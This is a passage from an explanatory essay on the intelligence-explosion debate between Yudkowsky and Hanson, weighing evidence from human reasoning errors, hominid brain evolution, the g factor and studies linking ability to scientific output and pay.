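Feedback can't achieve much if human minds are already near the best possible. Yudkowsky's main evidence that they aren't is human error. He thinks it's fair to blame the brain's design for the fact that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. The calculation takes nine single-digit products and some additions, all of which people learn in primary school, so the brain has the necessary content. It also has plenty of hardware, with about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The weak point is how it holds and combines partial results, which is a matter of architecture.

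Yudkowsky also cites the Wason selection task, a test of logical reasoning. In the usual version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the A and the 7 could break the rule, but most people leave out the 7. Yudkowsky admits that no single study establishes how badly designed the mind is, and that his view is an impression from long acquaintance with the field.

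Such failures make sense if brains evolved for other work. Yudkowsky thinks human brains adapted mostly to modelling and outwitting other humans, and finds it "downright incredible" that they can invent new computer science. Neurons also fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence, while a computer can run billions without a mistake. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had come close to an upper limit on intelligence so recently.

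The room for improvement seems to vary by task. Yudkowsky was impressed that the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who examined about two moves a second, could compete with IBM's Deep Blue, which examined vastly more. But a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was far ahead of Kasparov while using about 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a millionth of a crude estimate of the human brain's rate. Yudkowsky suspects that scientists at their best are somewhere in the very wide range between Kasparov losing to that program at chess and Kasparov losing to a pocket calculator at multiplication.

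Hanson replies that apparent biases may be sensible trade-offs of accuracy against speed and effort. Suppose a rule of thumb takes one second and is right 80% of the time, while careful reasoning takes ten seconds and is right 99% of the time. For a stream of small decisions, the rule gives 48 right answers a minute and careful reasoning gives about six. A psychologist who tested the rule on single questions would record a bias, but removing it would make the person worse off.

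A poorly designed brain would make systematic mistakes, but so would an excellent one with limited resources, so the mistakes only modestly favour large room for improvement. The multiplication example is stronger evidence, because most people would fail without paper even with ten minutes to spend. Hanson's side could answer that a bigger working memory would have used more energy than our ancestors could spare, since the brain already uses about 20% of the body's supply. But in that case evolution found a good design for an ape with a limited diet, and a data centre has a very different energy supply. Some of the resulting advantage would come from hardware, though, and calculators already give people the benefit of better arithmetic. So the argument makes a ceiling at the human level unlikely, but it doesn't show how much a better design would add to, say, chemistry.

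What a mind could eventually compute is a poor guide to how well it thinks in a reasonable time. This weakens another defence of the ceiling claim, which holds that humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with enough time and memory, so perhaps any human-level mind can think anything thinkable. But an immortal mouse would also be over that threshold, and Yudkowsky argues that an immortal person with endless paper could simulate von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

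### What ten thousand years of growth measured

Yudkowsky argues that the basic design of the human brain stayed fixed over the past ten thousand years, so the growth that came from agriculture, science and computers doesn't show what a better design could add. People could reinvest the gains in tools and schools, but they couldn't enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's low-level algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so he expects its growth to be far faster than human growth has been.

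Yudkowsky illustrates this with Moore's law. If engineers who think at a constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, then engineers who run on those computers would take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, and speeds would reach infinity after 36 months. He doesn't believe this will happen, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. But he argues that a trend produced by engineers of constant ability should break when their ability changes. In 2001 he asked a similar question of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace even after computers had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as their designers got smarter, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why they should.

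The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasts in 1976. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted.

Hanson prefers the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the present one. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better by remembering last year than by planning this year's trips. He groups advanced AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth. In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve its tools until it could dominate most industries. He counted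 at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history that had substantially changed world growth rates, and asked why a small AI project should be more believable than UberTool. Yudkowsky answered largely by pointing to how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

Yudkowsky objects that people who take the outside view each choose different comparisons. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and one online commentator chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a 0% success rate. This is a fair complaint, but Hanson's list also contains some evidence about better ways of thinking that the fixed-brain argument doesn't apply to. The emergence of animal brains and later of humans changed the design of minds, and the hominid record is where to look for the size of the second change.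 Written numerals and controlled experiments help people think about nearly any subject, so they also count at least partly as architecture, even though no brain changed.

A harder objection is that Yudkowsky's argument sets aside nearly all the available history, which makes his claim difficult to refute. Slow growth would show only how little a fixed brain can do, while fast growth would suggest that a better brain could do even more. On his account, then, ten thousand years of growth are about equally likely whether redesigning minds would bring large gains or small ones. His argument removes a reason to expect small gains but gives no reason to expect large ones. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, and AI is a more promising place to look because its developers do change the design.

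Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might exploit possibilities that nobody had foreseen. He conceded that this argument is impossible to defeat and therefore insensitive to reality, and he meant the rest of his case to stand without it. He made a similar complaint about his opponents, who could attribute humanity's success to one-time gains, such as language, that will never recur. Records of past growth could hardly prove or disprove that claim.

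The best-known model on Hanson's side also holds the design of minds fixed. In it, firms turn computers into skilled workers by copying "ems", software emulations of scanned human brains. Yudkowsky read the model as implying that larger, faster or better-designed minds would add little. Hanson replied that leaving such factors out of a formal model doesn't mean he considers them negligible. His estimate that the economy would double in about a month to a year therefore shows what copying human minds might do, but isn't evidence that better architecture would add little.

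### Which growth curves fit the record

To get past this exchange, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its view as growth curves relating cumulative investment to output, precisely enough that anyone could calculate the consequences. Each side would then state which curves it thinks the historical record rules out and how regular it assumes the remaining ones are. The next step would be to put the rival views into a common format. The most ambitious step would be to start with a wide range of possible curves, give simpler ones more initial weight, and update the weights on all the evidence.

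Yudkowsky wanted this partly because the records follow such different curves. Intel's research spending and the power of its chips both grew exponentially, but chip power grew faster. The number of scientific papers also grew exponentially, though he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He argues that these facts are compatible because each describes the returns on a different kind of investment, so nobody should project just one of the curves onto AI.

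In the fizzle case, exponentially growing investment yields only equal steps of output. If that were true of chip design, Intel's rising budgets would have added about the same amount of computing power each year. Chip power grew by doubling instead, so the fizzle curve is wrong for chip design, though it could still be right for the design of minds. Researchers have since studied a narrower form of the question by estimating returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

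Yudkowsky claims that history rules out most regular curves that would not lead to an explosion. The word "regular" matters because a curve that climbs smoothly to the human level and flattens just above it would fit everything people have achieved so far. He considers such a curve improbable because he sees no reason for the difficulty of improving minds to jump at exactly that point. Chollet's bound on intelligence would produce roughly this curve, and records of human achievement can't show which of them is right. Yudkowsky also admitted that if a seemingly trustworthy model predicted no explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

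## What human evolution shows

The design of the human brain changed a great deal over six million years, then barely changed in the past ten thousand. Apes much like chimpanzees became a species with writing, antibiotics and spacecraft. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that humanity's complete dominance over chimpanzees is a reason to think powerful improvements in brain architecture remain undiscovered. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that culture explains the dominance without any big architectural advantage.

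### How the brain changed

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva and colleagues, 2023) puts the average capacity of a human skull today at roughly 1,300 to 1,345 cubic centimetres, which makes the human brain a little over three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, at about 400 grams.

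For the first few million years of human evolution, brains grew little. The australopithecines, upright-walking apes from which our genus probably descends, had brains only a little larger than a chimpanzee's. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, date the start of sustained growth to about two million years ago, with plateaus along the way. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brain size increased mainly within species, rather than through larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones, and that it increased faster in more recent lineages.

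The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by turning brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei and counting samples of it. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports 86 billion neurons for the human brain and predicts 28 billion for a chimpanzee's. She also found that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in every species she compared, from mice to humans. She estimates neuron counts for extinct species from skull size, and multiplying those counts, in billions, by 6 gives a rough figure for the brain's daily energy use in kilocalories.

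| Species | Neurons (billions) | Brain energy (kcal a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 170 |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 | 160–210 |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 | 370 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 | 460–540 |
| People today | 86 | 520 |

The estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four brains, all from men. Another group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. He concludes that the true average could be from about 61 to 99 billion, so people may have between 2.2 and 3.5 times the number predicted for a chimpanzee.

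DeSilva and colleagues report that braincase volume averaged 1,459 cubic centimetres in Neanderthals and 1,458 in *Homo sapiens* from before 11,700 years ago. They think human brains have since shrunk by 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, or 7% to 10%. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the team's earlier data and found no change in 30,000 years, according to Villmoare's university, UNLV. DeSilva's team replied that the two had averaged the skulls in a way that hid the drop, and that several other large collections show it. Their case for some shrinkage looks strong, although they say bodies also became smaller in the same period.

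### Why a growing brain suggests that thinking paid

Yudkowsky bases his main inference on the brain's energy use, about 20% of the body's supply. An animal can use energy for its brain, its immune system or its young, and natural selection favours the division that leaves the most descendants. If an extra calorie helped more in the immune system than in the brain, animals that moved calories there would outbreed the rest. The shift would continue until an extra calorie helped about equally in each.

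Suppose a mutation lets a smaller brain do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking is worth little, the animal's descendants should keep the smaller brain and use less energy. Yudkowsky compares them to someone whose rooms are already bright enough, who buys more efficient bulbs and pays less for lighting. But if extra thinking is still valuable, the mutation makes each additional neuron more worthwhile, and the brain should grow until it uses more than 20%. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which using a fuel more efficiently can increase the total amount people burn. Since hominid brains grew, Yudkowsky infers that extra neurons were still producing useful thinking and that useful thinking was still leading to more descendants.

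This rules out only fairly steep declines in the returns. Suppose that the benefit of thinking rises with the square root of the amount, so that four times as much thinking is worth twice as much. If neurons become twice as efficient, the best brain for the animal uses twice as much energy. With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of thinking adds the same benefit, the best brain uses the same amount of energy as before, and if returns diminish faster than that, it uses less. Returns are logarithmic in Yudkowsky's fizzle, so a brain that grew because its design improved is evidence against the fizzle, at least for the problems that hominids faced.

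But the brain may instead have grown because energy became easier to get. Herculano-Houzel calculates that adding 60 billion neurons to an ape's brain takes 360 extra kilocalories a day, which great apes probably can't get from their raw diet. She thinks cooking supplied them, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat. In the same simple model, if energy became three times easier to get, the best brain would be three times as large, even with logarithmic returns and no improvement in design. So cooking weakens the inference a good deal, though thinking must have had some benefit, or humans would have used all the extra calories to raise children.

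A large brain may also have been an advantage only in competition with other people. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape*, quotes a philosopher who thinks brains have such large drawbacks that they must have come from a runaway contest within the species, like the antlers of the Irish elk. Each increase in brain size would then have helped people compete for mates or status, but perhaps not helped them get more food or stay safer. Yudkowsky grants that, to the extent this happened, human evolution would lead us to overestimate how useful extra thinking would be to a machine working on protein folding.

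Selection may not even have favoured large brains directly. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, selection acts on fertility, and brain size increases because the same genes affect both. This link appears only under certain conditions, including a harsh environment and what looks like cumulative culture. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that brains in the model also provide the skills for getting food, so thinking is useful there too. The model is highly simplified (its females reproduce by cloning, for example), but its fit to the fossils shows that growth in brain size alone can't prove what selection favoured.

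Yudkowsky also argues that if each improvement to the brain had been much harder to find or less useful than the last, evolution should have slowed down, but brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate. A mutation with an advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. A 0.03% advantage has a 0.06% chance and takes 87,500 generations, or about two million years. So improvements can't have become nearly useless while the brain was still changing quickly.

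Selection probably also focused more on brains as hominids came to compete by wit, which would make the same record consistent with steady returns rather than rising ones. Yudkowsky accepts this. He also accepts that the fossils provide little evidence about the size of the returns, because the number of descendants depends both on how much better a larger brain thinks and on how much thinking better helps a hominid reproduce. He gives the example of John von Neumann, who had one child.

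### More neurons or a better design

Extra thinking might have come from hardware instead of architecture, even if it brought large benefits. Herculano-Houzel finds that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It has about as many neurons as she would expect in a primate brain of its size, distributed among its main parts in the usual proportions. She suggests that people may owe their abilities simply to having more neurons than any other animal. If so, the comparison with chimpanzees supports the share claim, because architecture contributed little to the difference in abilities.

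Yudkowsky believes that most of the difference is in the brain's algorithms. He argues that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an australopithecine brain had been enough to produce a human, it would not have taken millions of years. But food shortages and the difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies could also have held brain size back. In that case, brains would have grown slowly on either view, which weakens his argument.

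Neuron counts can't settle the question, because two brains with the same number of neurons may connect them differently. According to Scientific American, the networks for language, toolmaking and imitation are enhanced in humans, and evolution seems to have reshaped an ancient reward area in a way that probably helps people attend to social signals. More neurons also don't reliably mean better thinking. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) reports that the link between neuron count and cognitive ability held in guppies bred for brain size but not in laboratory mice, and describes the evidence as ambiguous even for primates.

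Herculano-Houzel's comparison of primates with rodents shows that design affects how many neurons a brain of a given size can hold. When rodents evolve ten times as many neurons, their brains become about 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger. For the same increase, primate brains become only ten or eleven times as large. A brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh around 30 kilograms if it followed the rodent rule. Chimpanzees share the primate rule, so it doesn't explain why we differ from them, but without it the human brain could not have grown as it later did.

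Tripling the number of neurons is also a small increase in hardware for such a large change in ability. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against the view, suggested by Thorstad's examples, that each equal step in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power. *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Australopithecus* without a hundredfold increase in brain size. Either the design improved, or modest amounts of extra hardware can bring large gains, or the gap in individual ability is smaller than the difference between living in forests and living in cities suggests.

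### The explanation from culture

Hanson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich take the last of these possibilities seriously. In Hanson's account, language let humans pass on what they learned more precisely than chimpanzees could, and humans had more use for that knowledge because they had free hands and ranged more widely. He thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then very large ones.

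A simple calculation shows how such a threshold could work. If each generation invents one useful technique and passes on half of everything it knows, the group ends up with two techniques. It ends up with ten if each generation passes on 90%, and a hundred if each passes on 99%. The group that passes on 99% therefore has fifty times as many techniques as the group that passes on half, even though its members are no more inventive. The formula is the same as for Yudkowsky's multiplication factor, 1/(1 − k), with the fraction passed on in place of k.

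Henrich's evidence is largely about how clever people struggle without knowledge passed down to them. *Book Review*, an essay on his book *The Secret of Our Success* on the blog Slate Star Codex, repeats his description of how the people of Tierra del Fuego make an arrow. Right-handed archers use feathers from a bird's left wing, preferably an upland goose's, and tie them on with sinew from the back of a guanaco, a relative of the llama. No individual works all this out. In 1854 Americans led by the naval officer Isaac Strain went hungry in the jungle of Darien, in Panama, although their brains were as good as those of the Cuna people, who had lived well there for centuries.

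Comparisons of children with apes support the same conclusion. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave a long series of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes, getting about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing gesture, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. This fits the idea that humans specialize in learning from others. But the children were toddlers. Adult humans can do physics and adult chimpanzees can't, so the test leaves open how much individual reasoning develops later and how much of that depends on schooling.

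Yudkowsky doubts that better transmission would have been enough. He thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they probably wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years. In his view, human knowledge accumulated because people could both share ideas and understand them, and it makes no sense to credit only one of these abilities.

Hanson also replies that chimpanzees fail at even simple jobs in human society because most animals refuse to take orders. That may explain why nobody employs chimpanzees as cleaners, but it doesn't explain why none of them has learned to read a novel.

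Hanson cites culture as a reason to think that architectural gains are small, but how far it supports him depends on what counts as architecture. If architecture includes how a mind learns, it includes the brain's ability to learn language and copy others accurately, but not anatomical traits such as free hands. On that definition, Hanson's account implies that a modest change in architecture, with some help from anatomy, eventually had an enormous effect.

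### Three hundred thousand quiet years

Early human population growth provides a test of these explanations. Hanson argues that whatever first appeared in humans did not immediately let them support a larger population, but only made the population they could support grow faster. He concludes that any gains in brain architecture must have mainly helped innovations spread.

Fossil skulls fit well with the view that human success depended on accumulated knowledge. DeSilva and colleagues find no trend in the brain size of *Homo sapiens* between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago, so people had full-sized brains for nearly 290,000 years before they farmed. Population figures for that period are very rough, but if there were ten thousand people at the start and five million at the end, their numbers doubled about once every 32,000 years. If individual humans had been vastly better than other apes at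 surviving, they would probably have become common much sooner. Knowledge would have accumulated slowly from almost nothing, which could explain the delay.

Slow growth could also have other causes. Extra intelligence that people used mainly against each other wouldn't have increased the food supply, and disease or a changing climate could have kept populations small. Brain size may also have stopped changing well before the brain's wiring did. The years of slow growth therefore favour culture over individual brilliance, but not overwhelmingly.

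Early human history is better evidence for the conversion claim. People with minds about as good as ours produced very little for most of our species' existence, because they had few companions and almost no earlier knowledge to build on. A new kind of mind today could avoid that delay by starting with what humans have already written.

### The planets where nobody is asking

There is another problem with inferring from human evolution that intelligence is easy to produce. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, it must have evolved wherever someone is wondering about it. Yudkowsky reports an analysis of this bias by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which builds on earlier work by Hanson.

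If many burglars each had five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred, nearly all would fail. The few who succeeded would have spent about the same time on each lock, however hard it was, because anyone who took the usual time on even one lock would have run out of time. Similarly, if evolution had to get through several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of the few planets where it succeeded.

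Life on Earth is about four billion years old, so a handful of very unlikely evolutionary steps should lie hundreds of millions of years apart. The path from something like a chimpanzee to a human took about six million years, which is far too short for one of them. Yudkowsky concludes that this path was about as easy for evolution as it looks, and that the path from something like a mouse, which took about fifty million years, probably was too. A very unlikely step could still have happened earlier, before the first mice. Even then, engineers might not find that step hard. They build wheels easily, although evolution has produced freely rotating ones only a few times.

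Another bias remains after this correction. People study the lineage in which brains kept growing because it is their own. According to *From fossils to mind*, a 2023 review, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* lived fairly recently with brains less than half the mass of ours. Extra thinking evidently wasn't a net advantage everywhere, even for close relatives. Yudkowsky's energy argument therefore describes returns in an unusually favourable case.

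### A threshold crossed once, or one of many

Someone who expects large gains can read this as a small change in a mind that had huge effects. Brain size roughly tripled, the layout stayed much the same, and the resulting species transformed the planet. Someone who expects small gains can accept these facts but argue that the change was a one-time event, because humans have already passed the point at which knowledge starts to accumulate.

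Yudkowsky disputes the second reading. Even if the ability to share knowledge is a threshold, he argues, people may be only 1% of the way past it, since they share ideas slowly through speech and writing, while AIs might copy whole skills between thousands of minds. A sceptic can answer that going from no sharing to 1% may matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the printing press, which came long after speech and writing and, he thinks, brought larger returns than either.

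In the example of the techniques, raising the share that each generation passes on from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the total by ten again, so gains could continue past the threshold. But real people now lose little of what their ancestors knew, because they can write it down. They are limited instead by the time it takes to learn it, and scientists spend decades in education before they add anything. A mind that learned much faster, or could copy what another had learned, would escape that limit. Hanson would attribute the copying to silicon rather than architecture, but faster learning is architectural on almost any definition.

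The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a different reason for doubting that AI will repeat the human leap. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* explains his view that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to accumulate culture, so large improvements were available at once when that ability became useful. AI developers work on whatever makes their systems more useful, so they would not leave such an easy gain unused for millions of years. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* similarly attributes the leap to culture removing a single bottleneck, the passing of knowledge between generations. This is a good reason to expect fewer sudden jumps, but it doesn't limit the total gain, because developers who constantly look for improvements might find the same gains in smaller steps.

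*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that a general design many orders of magnitude more efficient is unlikely to exist. Evolution tried out designs for intelligent circuits over hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in distant lineages, and AI researchers have since arrived at them too. This convergence is evidence for a limit, but mostly on designs that evolution could reach by small steps from existing nerve cells. Evolution also failed to produce wheels in nearly every lineage, although wheels work very well.

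Yudkowsky is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed thresholds, but not that a species so young and still unable to redesign its own mind has already crossed all the important ones. Human evolution includes one clear case of a change in minds that produced enormous gains, so such changes are possible. We can't tell from one case how many more there are, because the evidence would look the same whether that threshold was the last or the first of many.

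## What differences between people show

Any two people's brains have nearly the same design, and differ far less from each other than from a chimpanzee's. Yet one person may prove a famous theorem while the other struggles with fractions. Yudkowsky and others infer that small changes to a mind's design can greatly change what it achieves. Researchers can check this better than claims about extinct apes, because they have tested large numbers of people and tracked their later lives.

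Achievement also depends on schooling, money, luck and how others hand out rewards. So the inference holds only to the extent that gaps in achievement come from differences in thinking, and those differences come from something like design.

### The g factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as vocabulary and reaction speed. Psychologists call the common element g, for general ability. To estimate it, they give many people a varied set of tests and calculate the single score that best accounts for how the results vary together. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) reports that g typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in performance, and that people keep roughly the same rank on g whichever tests researchers use. An IQ score estimates g on a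 scale where the average is 100 and one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is 15 points.

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky cited the g factor as well as chimpanzees. If one quality helps with nearly every mental task, a designer might be able to increase it. Such a quality is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's later argument that there is no one place to improve intelligence.

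Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that g could arise without any difference in architecture. If people who are good with words tend to marry people who are good with numbers, their children will tend to inherit both abilities, even if separate genes and circuits produce them. One ability may also help develop another, as when a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook. Or people may differ in some resource that the whole brain uses, such as its chemistry. He saw little reason to believe that people with high IQs have a design feature that others lack.

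### Brain size and wiring

Brain size is the most obvious resource that could differ between people, but it explains little of the variation in their IQ. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Size therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation, and someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would have an expected IQ of about 103.6. The estimated correlation ranges from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which studies are included and how they are combined. It has also fallen over time, and the first study to use brain scans reported 0.51. A British sample of 18,363 people, cited in *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), gave 0.275. Men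 also have substantially larger brains than women on average, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no sex difference in average intelligence.

A weak correlation between brain size and IQ doesn't show that hardware hardly matters, because brains vary too little in size for it to explain much of the variation in IQ, even if size were very valuable. Suppose one standard deviation of brain volume is about 10%. Each extra 10% then goes with 0.24 standard deviations of IQ. A tenfold increase takes about 24 successive 10% increases, so it would be worth nearly six standard deviations. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) arrives at a range of two to six by similar reasoning. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since nobody has a brain ten times the usual size. The correlation may also not be causal, since good nutrition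 in childhood might raise both size and IQ. An earlier pooled analysis, *Meta analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence*, warns against treating brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. Still, the calculation shows how a factor that explains little of the variation between people could have a large absolute effect.

Most of the variation in IQ must come from something other than brain size. Buchanan and colleagues mapped the connections between brain regions in 38,824 people and found that people with higher g tended to have stronger connections across every lobe, rather than only in a small set of pathways. These associations were weak and partly reflected brain size, because the average association for a region fell from 0.10 to 0.03 once the researchers corrected the number of connections for volume.

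Hanson is probably right, then, that clever people don't have a special part. The pattern looks more like a brain-wide setting that varies from person to person. But Yudkowsky's inference doesn't depend on a special part. If small differences in how well a brain's regions communicate help with nearly every subject, then adjusting such settings would count as a gain in architecture by the usual test. Comparing people can't show how much a new kind of design would help, because everybody in the sample has the same basic design.

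### What a little more ability is worth

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a cleaner test than most of whether small differences in ability matter near the top. Each year, teenagers from around the world attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. Among competitors from the same country and year, each additional point went with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A difference of one standard deviation, or 11 points, corresponded to about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later work.

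Gold medallists were also fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments. People give that number too much weight. Only nine or ten of the competitors, about 0.2%, won a Fields Medal, and because the prize goes to at most four mathematicians every four years, a small lead can decide who gets one.

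The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, found a similar pattern. Stanley gave bright 12- and 13-year-olds a test meant for university applicants. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who later ran the study, found that even within the top 1%, the highest quarter earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest quarter. In 2013 their team reported on 320 people who had scored at about the one-in-10,000 level before age 13. By age 38, around 44% had a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine, compared with a few per cent of Americans.

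In these studies, the benefits of higher ability don't shrink near the top of the human range, so the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold looks wrong. The finding is also mild evidence against the claim that human minds are close to the best possible, because if they were, one might expect the benefits to shrink near the top.

However, neither study can show where the ability came from. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" for a teenager's problem-solving capacity, whether innate or learned, and years of training add mental content. A good result may also help a competitor get into a better university, so that a small early lead grows for reasons unrelated to thinking.

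Their other main finding supports the conversion claim. Competitors from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than people from rich countries with the same score. The gap in publications was about as large as the gap associated with scoring 13 points lower out of 42. Some of these competitors may have preferred better-paid work, but Chollet's person born ten thousand years too early is an extreme case of the same gap between ability and output.

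### Shockley's eight steps

Test scores form a bell curve, but most scientists publish little and a small number publish a great deal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, about 25 have two and about one has ten.

The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for racist claims about intelligence, proposed an explanation in 1957. He reasoned that a scientist must do about eight things well to publish a paper, such as finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, writing it up and learning from criticism. If output is proportional to the product of these abilities, someone 50% better at each produces 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as much, and someone 10% better produces about twice as much.

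Multiplication also explains the uneven distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and a sum of many varying quantities tends to follow a bell curve. When the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, output itself has a long upper tail.

Shockley's model predicts larger differences in output if the same people are good at every step. Suppose the logarithm of each ability has a standard deviation of 0.2, which means that people typically differ by about 20%. If the eight abilities vary independently, a scientist one standard deviation above the median produces 1.8 times the median output. If they are perfectly correlated, the figure is five times. The g factor suggests that the real correlation is somewhere in between, but anything that raised all the abilities at once would multiply output as in the second case.

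In Shockley's model, a 25-fold gap in output can come from a 50% advantage at each of eight steps, so the existence of extraordinary scientists doesn't show that their minds are extraordinarily better. But a designer who made a mind 50% better at every step would also get a 25-fold increase in output. Several of the steps, such as having the determination to send a paper off, have little to do with how well a mind thinks, so the gain from a better architecture would be smaller. If it gave a 50% improvement at only four of the eight steps, output would rise fivefold.

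The total gain also depends heavily on whether the steps multiply. If a scientist does eight jobs one after another and is 50% faster at each, the whole project goes 1.5 times as fast, not 25 times. Steps multiply when doing one badly makes the others less valuable, as when a brilliant analysis is wasted on a dull problem.

Programmers offer a rough comparison because many experiments have timed them on a fixed problem. In 1968 Harold Sackman and his colleagues reported that the slowest of 12 experienced programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug the same program. People still repeat that ratio, but it compares the extremes of a tiny group who didn't all work under the same conditions. Around 1999 Lutz Prechelt reanalysed the data along with data from many later experiments, and found that the slower quarter of a group usually takes only a few times as long as the faster quarter.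 That is closer to what we would expect if the steps mostly add up. Deciding which program is worth writing probably has a multiplying effect, but these experiments don't measure it.

Suppose instead that each of Shockley's eight steps is a chance to fail. A scientist who succeeds at each step 60% of the time finishes 1.7% of projects, while one who succeeds 90% of the time finishes 43%. The second scientist is 50% better at each step and finishes about 25 times as many projects. But a perfect scientist would finish only 2.3 times as many as the second, so the gap between two people can be very large even when the better one has little room to improve.

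A perfect scientist could attempt harder projects, on which the second scientist would nearly always fail. The value of better design then depends on how many valuable projects are just out of reach, and comparing people on the projects they already do won't show how many there are.

### Pay, prizes and getting there first

Pay is a convenient measure of output because governments record it for almost everyone. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants,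 doctors, professors and judges were also unrelated to ability.

This suggests that very high pay reflects something other than thinking ability, and the University of Amsterdam (2023) reports that the researchers suspect luck and family background. But top earners' average ability of one standard deviation above the mean is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If ability and pay had a correlation of 0.4 and no plateau, the top 1% of earners, who are about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in pay, would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability.

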